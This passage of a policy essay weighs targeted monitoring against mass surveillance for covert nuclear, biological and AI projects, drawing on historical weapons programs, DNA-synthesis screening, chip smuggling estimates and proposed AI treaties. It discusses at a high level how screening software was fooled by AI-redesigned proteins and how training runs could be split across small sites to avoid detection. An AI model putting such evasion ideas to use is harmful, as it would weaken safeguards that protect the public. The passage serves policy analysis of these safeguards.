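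More fundamentally, they tie the growth of concealment to the growth of AI, although better advice doesn't produce uranium. They cap concealment to represent physical limits, but the cap is about twice the highest score that ordinary detection reaches, so it does little to help detection keep up. If bomb material remains as hard to make as it is now, their faster scenarios are too pessimistic. Those scenarios would be much more plausible if AI made small enrichment plants easy to build, because producing bomb material would then be less of a chokepoint.

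### Watching materials instead of people

Premise 4 is literally true of nuclear weapons, because safeguards that covered only declared plants missed secret ones in at least four countries. But governments responded by letting inspectors into more places and tracking more equipment, without having to watch everybody. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and the test-ban organization spent about $100 million in 2020. Together, these amounts are less than a four-thousandth of the $1.16 trillion a year that Bostrom's panopticon would cost at the price he gives.

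The comparison is too favorable to the inspectors, because intelligence services spend far more and some of them intercept ordinary people's communications. Monitoring is also only one reason that just nine states have nuclear weapons, since alliances and diplomacy persuaded many governments not to pursue them. Even so, targeted monitoring has found or deterred a good deal of cheating without tracking whole populations. This was possible because a bomb needs a scarce material that usually takes a state years to produce, and only a handful of states ever tried to produce it in secret.

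## Footprints of covert biological weapons projects

Biological weapons projects are the hardest to detect by their footprints, because they may have no stage comparable to the production of nuclear bomb material for monitors to focus on.

Microbes multiply, so a project can start from a sample too small to see. Inspectors can't track a culture by quantity as they do uranium, because anyone who removes a little can grow more to replace it. Hospitals, universities, breweries and drug companies all grow microbes, so the equipment isn't distinctive. Developing a vaccine often requires handling the pathogen it protects against. Hostile work can look legitimate until somebody prepares to release the agent, which leaves little time to act. Many dangerous pathogens occur in nature, so there is no good chokepoint. The closest is made-to-order DNA, but hundreds of companies sell it and some projects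 could do without it.

### How three secret programs came to light

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, and then expanded its program. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people. Western governments learned its scale only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a program ten times larger than they had suspected. Biopreparat's second-ranking scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed this after defecting to the United States in 1992.

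A strong clue had emerged ten years before Pasechnik's defection, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a Russian magazine reported the release that November, and Western agencies alleged a violation of the treaty. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Soviet doctors took nine years to give the United States information about the accident, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it after thirteen. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programs, adds that nearly a decade after the first defection, Western experts had still not been able to visit the Defence Ministry's own facilities.

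Biopreparat's footprint was enormous, but from outside it looked like a drug industry. A guardian would have needed its own access to the laboratories. More surveillance of Soviet citizens would not have helped, because the Soviet state already watched them closely and used that surveillance to keep the program secret.

Iraq's program is the best evidence of what inspectors can do. After the Gulf War, the UN created a commission, UNSCOM, to disarm Iraq, with much stronger powers than an ordinary treaty gives. Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological program. It said its factory at Al Hakam made protein for animal feed, and one inspection report concluded that the site could not produce biological weapons. CBW Events, a chronology of the period, cites a former official's account that this report infuriated some of the team's inspectors.

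In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed its evidence and tried to tally the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired, according to a report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Growth media are food for microbes, and hospitals use them for diagnostic tests. The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* reports that Iraq had bought 42 tons of media and that inspectors could account for only 22. Iraq said it had used the rest for diagnostic tests, but a former inspector said, "You could never in your lifetime use 20 tons in any hospital." The arms control website The Trench adds that the media were the wrong type for Iraqi hospitals, and that some of the equipment at Al Hakam didn't fit Iraq's claim that the plant made animal feed.

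UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq first admitted to an offensive program on July 1, 1995, but denied putting any agent into weapons. On August 8, Hussein Kamel, the general who had been responsible for all of Iraq's weapons programs, left for Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with agent. Inspectors had needed four years in a defeated country to get this far. Their best evidence was an implausibly large quantity of an ordinary product, and a much smaller program would not have left that evidence.

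The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how long a private group could work on weapons before police stopped it. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* says that the cult opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases and the Japanese parliament. The toxin was so crudely made that it was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighborhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no person was hurt. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts* calls this the most extensive non-state program yet discovered and concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and police raided its laboratories in force only after it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in March 1995,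 five years after the first laboratory opened.

Near-total monitoring would very probably have caught Aum, because its members had to work and talk together for years. But a proper investigation of the complaints in 1993 might also have caught it, without watching anybody else.

Other programs may remain undiscovered. Baker argues that nuclear secrets tend to come out because a bomb deters enemies only if they know about it. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because the treaty forbids every member to have them, so a government that has them gains little by announcing it.

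### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no independent body to inspect them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections while diplomats were drafting the treaty. Western governments accepted a ban without them, partly because they thought germ weapons had little military value. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. It was also unclear how anyone could verify such a ban, because forbidden work so closely resembles permitted work.

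A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. In 2022 Russia complained about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add verification. It would have required them to declare their most relevant facilities, accept visits to them, and submit to investigations if another member accused them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats but would expose its biodefense work and its companies' trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and for the next two decades the members mostly discussed less contentious matters. In 2022 they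 created a working group to discuss verification, among other subjects. It was still meeting in December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

UNSCOM's history partly supports the American objection. Its inspectors had exceptional powers and still took four years to get a confession, so visitors with ordinary powers would probably have done worse. But the inspectors disproved Iraq's story by comparing its declarations with its purchases. Under the protocol, a state with a large program would have had to lie consistently about its buildings, staff and supplies for years. That might have exposed a program the size of Biopreparat, but it would have done almost nothing to expose a cult.

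### What narrower measures can detect

Governments have turned to measures that watch particular products, places or diseases. The table shows their legal status in late 2026.

| Measure | What it detects | When | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Orders that match dangerous sequences, and suspicious buyers | Before the DNA ships | US: a condition of federal research funding, phased in by October 2027. EU and New Zealand: proposed. UK: voluntary |
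| Controls on benchtop synthesizers | Attempts to print dangerous sequences inside a laboratory | Before the machine prints | US: part of the same funding rule. EU and New Zealand: proposed. UK: voluntary |
| Laboratory licensing | Who holds listed pathogens, and where | Before and during the work | US: law requires registration and background checks for listed pathogens. Rules elsewhere vary |
| Sequencing of wastewater and travellers | Genetic traces of a disease that is already spreading | After release | Mostly public health programs, often voluntary for travellers. EU: a directive requires some wastewater monitoring, with national laws due in 2027 |

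The White House issued its new policy on screening synthetic DNA orders on November 5, 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who takes federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers, run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through verified screening software, and report flagged orders to the authorities. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that suppliers previously largely vouched for themselves, whereas the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and test the software.

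The policy doesn't bind laboratories without federal money, which do an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market, but neither has passed. They have unusual support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

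Screening of nucleic acid orders is limited abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers visibly screen their orders. The share of orders that go unscreened is smaller than that count suggests, because the biggest firms are more likely to screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, estimate that a rule for everyone who sells to American customers, including foreign suppliers, could cover roughly half of the world's orders. They expect the EU to adopt its law in 2027 and say that New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

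Screening also has to work where it exists. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organization with no laboratory ordered material related to the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's own screening consortium. A guardian would need realistic trials like this one, although it was a single test of one kind of order, conducted before the new American policy.

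*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers would screen orders, and 90 percent would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applied to the suppliers that screen, someone who tried to buy a dangerous sequence from a randomly chosen supplier would be caught about 72 percent of the time. Real attackers would look for a lax supplier, so another goal is to keep them from knowing which suppliers are lax. Even if these goals were met, screening alone would be far less reliable than a guardian needs against a disease that kills billions after one release.

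AI has already forced one repair. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins on a computer so that screening software often failed to recognize them. They never made the proteins. They warned the software's developers before publishing, and most of the developers updated their products, which then caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. Zakaria and colleagues report that later tests still found uneven performance. The episode is encouraging because defenders found the flaw first, but a guardian would have to win that race every time. (Encrypted screening, which hides customers' orders from the screener, raises separate questions.)

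Benchtop synthesizers could make supplier checks irrelevant by moving production into the customer's laboratory. The new American policy therefore requires the machines to reject any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall's objection that the policy covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back the many already in use, but doesn't require it. Gronvall also points out that scientists can alter pathogens in many ways that don't involve synthesizing DNA from scratch. The bioengineer Drew Endy adds that NIST has a lot to do quickly and no guarantee of funding.

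Licensing covers mainly the people who apply for licenses, just as early nuclear safeguards covered only the plants that states declared. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents found near Las Vegas. A license also doesn't show what its holder intends. Anthrax mailed to American journalists and senators in 2001 killed five people. The FBI took nearly seven years to conclude that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, and the scientist died before any trial. A policy announced in 2026 gives institutions more responsibility. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, who says the policy will hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research.

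### Catching the preparation or catching the release

Unlike the other measures, sequencing wastewater cannot prevent an attack, because it detects a disease only once people are infected. But it doesn't require knowing who the attacker is or what equipment they used, and it works equally well on natural outbreaks and accidents.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a release infects 10 people in a city of 10 million and that the number infected doubles every four days. A system that detects the disease once one person in 1,000 is infected will do so after about 40 days, when 10,000 people have it. A system ten times as sensitive will detect it after about 27 days, when 1,000 people have it. By then travellers may have taken the disease abroad, so swabs at airports there might detect it first.

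In terms of premise 3, such a system leaves the interception rate at zero but reduces the damage from a successful attack. The value of the extra 13 days depends on whether anyone can use them, for example to produce vaccines or clean the air in buildings, and on whether governments tell each other what they find. The Soviet Union knew about the outbreak in Sverdlovsk but concealed its cause.

### How much skill AI supplies

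Aum Shinrikyo's failure is the main historical reason to think that biological weapons are hard to make. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, attributes the difficulty to the practical skill required. He says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe, whereas biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

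AI is good at the laboratory knowledge that can be written down. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), the nonprofit SecureBio's set of questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties.

In a trial in the summer of 2025, access to AI models did not clearly help novices with hands-on laboratory work. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

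The trial is better evidence than the exam of what beginners can do, and it is consistent with Danzig's account. It has two large limitations. AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and the participants were novices, while a group like Aum can recruit people with scientific training, who might benefit more from the same advice. Mehta and Hopkins write that AI now affects nearly every step of developing a biological weapon and that automated laboratories make the problem worse, but they don't measure how much easier any step has become.

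Small changes in skill could greatly raise the interception rate a guardian needs. When only one in 10,000 of Bostrom's 8,000 would-be destroyers could make the weapon, stopping 87.5 percent of attempts was enough to keep expected successes at 0.1. If AI raised that share to one in 100, 80 of them would be capable, and the guardian would have to stop 99.875 percent of attempts to meet the same target. None of the measures in the table comes close to that rate.

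Even so, the extra attackers might still be detectable. A beginner who depends on a company's AI model for advice leaves a record with that company, which can refuse to help or alert the police. Someone who sends experiments to an automated laboratory has to get them past its operator. Either company could stop an attacker, though downloadable AI models make the first easier to avoid. Biological weapons would be a reason to monitor the general population only if untrained people could carry out the whole project in private, with common materials and an adviser that reports to nobody. The trial suggests that AI had not made this possible by mid-2025, but a guardian would have to keep repeating the trial with newer models to know whether that is still true.

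## Footprints of covert AI projects

A secret project to build frontier AI would have a physical footprint closer to that of a uranium plant than a biology laboratory, because it would need thousands of specialized chips, a large supply of electricity, cooling equipment, buildings and skilled staff. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. An Nvidia H100 chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so Colossus 2 could run about 675,000 of them.

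AI chips are the chokepoint for covert AI projects. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and that only a few factories can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI requires it. A guardian could achieve less by tracking chips if many can go missing or if a dangerous project needs only a few.

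### How monitors would find each trace

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

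The hardware layers work best on chips that inspectors already know about, since inspectors can't attach sensors to chips they haven't found. Their main use against secret projects is indirect. If a state can't misuse its declared chips unnoticed, it has to get undeclared ones, and inspectors can concentrate on finding those.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding undeclared chips by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow, whereas a hidden data center may be hard to spot, and several small ones can increasingly do the work of a large one. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in.

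New chips could also report where they are. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds must be fairly near Singapore. This check would not require visiting the owner and would reveal only a rough location. But the owner could fake the answer if the chip's security failed, and the millions of chips already sold don't have the feature.

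Electricity use and heat are harder to hide than chips, but less distinctive. A thousand H100s use about as much power as a thousand American homes, and nearly all of it becomes heat that the building has to shed. Power companies can see the demand, and satellites can photograph the construction and cooling equipment. But ordinary cloud computing and many factories leave similar traces, so these signs are mostly useful for choosing which sites to inspect. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers.

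Any employee of a secret project might reveal it. Suppose each employee independently had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year (an invented figure). A project with 500 employees would then have about a 92 percent chance of exposure within the year, and one with 20 employees less than a 10 percent chance. A government can reduce this risk by choosing loyal people and punishing leaks. It would also need fewer people if AI systems did more of the work.

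Most of these tools don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programs and interviews are ready now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Even on pessimistic assumptions, they think states could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. That estimate mainly concerns data centers that inspectors can enter, and checking those is easier than finding hidden ones.

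### The hardware limits in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets limits on both training runs and chips. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

These limits are low enough to ban a repeat of work that companies had already done by early 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous, and because they wanted to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. Once such a system exists, a guardian has to control everyone who might run a copy, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

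An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and real training runs might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and 16 would need about five years. This is roughly why the treaty requires owners to register clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents but not smaller ones. The threshold is imperfect, because 16 chips would pass the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days.

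The treaty defines a cluster as chips in one place, chips with a very fast connection between them, or chips anywhere that work together on the same job. Under the original wording, somebody could have hidden a forbidden training run by spreading it over many small sites, each under the limit. This was already illegal, but an inspector who found one site would have had trouble showing that it was part of anything larger.

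In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed a fix that would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on distributed clusters and require five times as many sites. A covert project would then involve tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians visiting them could report it.

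These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, so they could be far off. It still seems right that splitting a project up makes each part harder to notice, while adding people and purchases that might expose the whole project.

The treaty would also require governments to find the chips that companies have already sold, using sales records, mandatory reports, power data, inspections and intelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that this would be worthwhile even if new production soon made the old chips a small part of the total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They also reject a purely voluntary count, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

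### Could monitors find 98.5 percent of the chips?

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out a rival proposal, "Plan A", which accepts that some chips will stay hidden. Under this plan, the United States and China would slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can audit. The project's members offer this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

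Alexander, who wrote some of the text, reports the team's estimate that monitors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5 percent and used them as well as it could, it would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

The project's supplement on covert projects is less definite. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of that range, so it is a reasonable figure for a cautious planner.

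The supplement's range is a share of the *world's* chips, whereas Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5 percent of *China's*. China had roughly 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. If it still had that share when the deal began, 1.4 percent of the world's chips would be about 15 percent of China's.

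The estimate of a decade may come from a branch of the scenario that follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. If so, it applies to a project one-sixth the size of the one Alexander describes. The team's median estimate of what China could divert is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as in this branch, though it doesn't allow for the chance that somebody finds the chips later.

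Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, defends the general approach in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thinks that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centers owned by big companies, so monitors could ignore laptops and the odd server at a startup. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 percent to the price of a new data center.

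### Why so many smuggled chips got through

The record of export controls is much less encouraging. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

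Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. For the second, it estimated how many dealers sell smuggled chips in China and how many chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

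Earlier estimates are broadly consistent with this. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Some of the evidence is a mismatch in quantities, like the one that exposed Iraq's biological program. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Such a gap justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent it on to China.

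Joint inspection would probably do much better than export controls, because export controls give American officials no right to enter a Chinese data center. The Chinese government has no reason to help enforce them, and reselling the chips inside China is legal. Many smuggled chips are presumably running in ordinary commercial data centers, where an inspector could count them. Under a treaty, a company that wanted chips for permitted work could also keep them openly in a monitored facility, so it would have less reason to deal with smugglers.

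Inspection would help less against a government that meant to cheat, because that government would control the police, customs and access to the sites. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but this may change as governments realize what is at stake.

An American negotiator who had only sales records could not tell a complete Chinese declaration from one that left out several times what Plan A is supposed to tolerate. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 6 percent of the world's total at the time, which is four times Plan A's limit of 1.5 percent. Plan A's figure may still be achievable, but only if inspectors and intelligence services greatly reduce the uncertainty, preferably before a deal gives anyone a reason to start hiding chips.

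A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for American officials to require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. The think tank IFP has recommended that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power, without waiting for an agreement.

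### How much hidden computing power is tolerable

If Epoch AI's percentages are right, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is about 330,000. If all of these could work together at 40 percent of their top speed, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two hours. In three months they could complete a run a thousand times larger. Finding 98.5 percent of the world's chips would therefore do almost nothing to enforce the draft treaty against a state that had hidden the rest. To keep a hidden project from reaching 10^24 FLOP within a year, monitors would have to limit it to fewer than about 80 H100s.

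Plan A can tolerate so many more hidden chips because Kokotajlo wants to keep hidden projects from overtaking the monitored ones, whereas Scher and colleagues want nobody to train a system above a certain level. The monitored projects would keep improving and would have at least 60 times as many chips.

He also has an argument for people who think a small project could reach superintelligence quickly. If 1 percent of the world's chips could get there in two years, the big AI companies, with most of the other 99 percent, could get there in a few months. Anyone who is very afraid of hidden projects should therefore be even more afraid of the current open race.

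This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to the race. It is less reassuring about a complete halt, because the hidden project would then be the only one making progress. Two years would be a short time for a government that had stopped its own research and didn't know it had a competitor.

### The shrinking footprint

Better algorithms weaken both plans. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. At that rate, training that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. Sixteen H100s could then do in about a week what now takes 1,000 of them a month. The sixteen would draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than some public car chargers deliver.

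The threefold figure describes past language models. The rate might rise if AI systems do AI research, or fall if research is restricted. The table shows how long the hardware limit would last at different rates, assuming the trend continues smoothly and chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Until 16 H100s can match today's 10^24 run in a month | Until one H100 can | Until 16 H100s can match a 10^27 run in a month |
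|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.9 years | 9.9 years | 15.9 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 years | 6.3 years | 10.0 years |
| Fivefold | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 6.8 years |
| Tenfold | 1.8 years | 3.0 years | 4.8 years |

If a dangerous system takes at least 10^27 operations to train, the limit of 16 chips would last about ten years at the threefold rate. Lowering it to eight would add less than eight months and require many more owners to register their chips.

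The computation needed may also fall suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could make a safe limit obsolete before governments agree on a new one. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about how worried to be about small clusters. One expected that researchers, if left free to publish, would probably find an algorithm that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centers would then fail even if governments enforced them well. Another replied that roughly 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so it does little for someone with only a few chips. If that is right, the table is far too pessimistic about small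 clusters. Neither reader proved their case, and how much algorithmic progress helps small clusters may be the most important unknown about monitoring AI through hardware.

As the footprint of a dangerous project shrinks, targeted monitoring becomes nearly total. If a project needs thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on large data centers. If it needs 16, they also have to monitor universities and small companies, and if it needs one or two, they have to add hobbyists and eventually anyone with a good computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and say it is "certainly not morally desirable". Alexander thinks that deals between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once academic hardware is enough for a dangerous project, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

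This is the strongest case for premise 4, because here a narrow system that works well at first stops working as technology improves. It is also why the draft treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as chips.

### What a large lead changes

A guardian that kept improving might be able to ignore small rivals. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. Suppose the guardian keeps up that pace, while a hidden project stays at 1 percent of the guardian's initial computing power but learns of every new algorithm immediately. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the hidden project starts a little under two years behind the guardian and is more than four and a half years behind after five years.

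Yet the hidden project has also improved, and after a little over four years it can do everything the guardian could do at the start. It can now do more harm to everyone else, even though it has become less able to overpower the guardian. A lead of several years would probably let the guardian stop cyberattacks or robots, but not a fast-spreading disease, unless the guardian had used the time to prepare defenses.

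Under a halt the frontier stays fixed, so the same hidden project would catch up with it in those four years and then pass it. To prevent this, a halt has to stop nearly all progress in algorithms, find nearly all the chips, or end before the hidden project catches up. Under Plan A, most progress is instead meant to come from additional chips because, unlike new algorithms, they would not leak to hidden projects.

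With that choice, both countries could use all the new chips in an unrestricted race if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo expects they might have ten or even a hundred times more computing power than when the deal began, so a dash to superintelligence that would once have taken a year might take a month. To address this, Plan A would let each country disable or destroy the other's new data centers. A large lead also gives whoever holds it a great deal of power, so people who fear the guardian more than its rivals may prefer the halt, with its stricter monitoring of chips.

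### The legal position in December 2026

No treaty limits the size of AI training runs or requires states to declare their chips. The European Union's AI Act uses training computation to identify models subject to extra duties, but doesn't ban large runs.

American export controls are the main legal restriction on where chips go, and they have loosened. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule under which officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. IFP estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so legal sales could exceed everything smugglers are thought to have brought in through 2025. Legal sales would at least leave a record of the first buyer.

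In the newest commitments, made under the White House accord of September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Auditors who examine the work of the company that hired them can't look for data centers that belong to someone else.

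On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. The United States and China, whose cooperation both MIRI's treaty and Plan A require, did not sign the Paris Call.

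## Monitoring research and ideas

Limits on chips would fail if better algorithms let a few computers do the work of a data center, and tracking materials would fail against a weapon made from common materials, like Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes". In both cases knowledge would be the only scarce input left, so the guardian would have to monitor research, and perhaps what researchers tell each other.

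*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) named the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. Its many types of information hazard include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. There are also attention hazards, where the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing out which of them matter. A guardian can lock up data much as it locks up plutonium, but it can't contain an idea this way because other people can think of it independently.

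### Szilard's dilemma

In Bostrom's story, Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to stay silent without telling them the secret. The real Szilard had an easier task, because the physicists he approached already knew about nuclear fission, but he still had great trouble persuading them.

In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America and France not to publish on whether fission releases the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his team published anyway about six weeks later. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Two days after that, two German chemists wrote to their country's army about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

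A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. With Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay publication. One paper from that year, on what turned out to be the route to plutonium, was not published until 1946. Enrico Fermi's team also withheld measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it, and spent the war short of heavy water, the alternative. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered, but the secrecy did little harm, mostly delaying some papers in one field.

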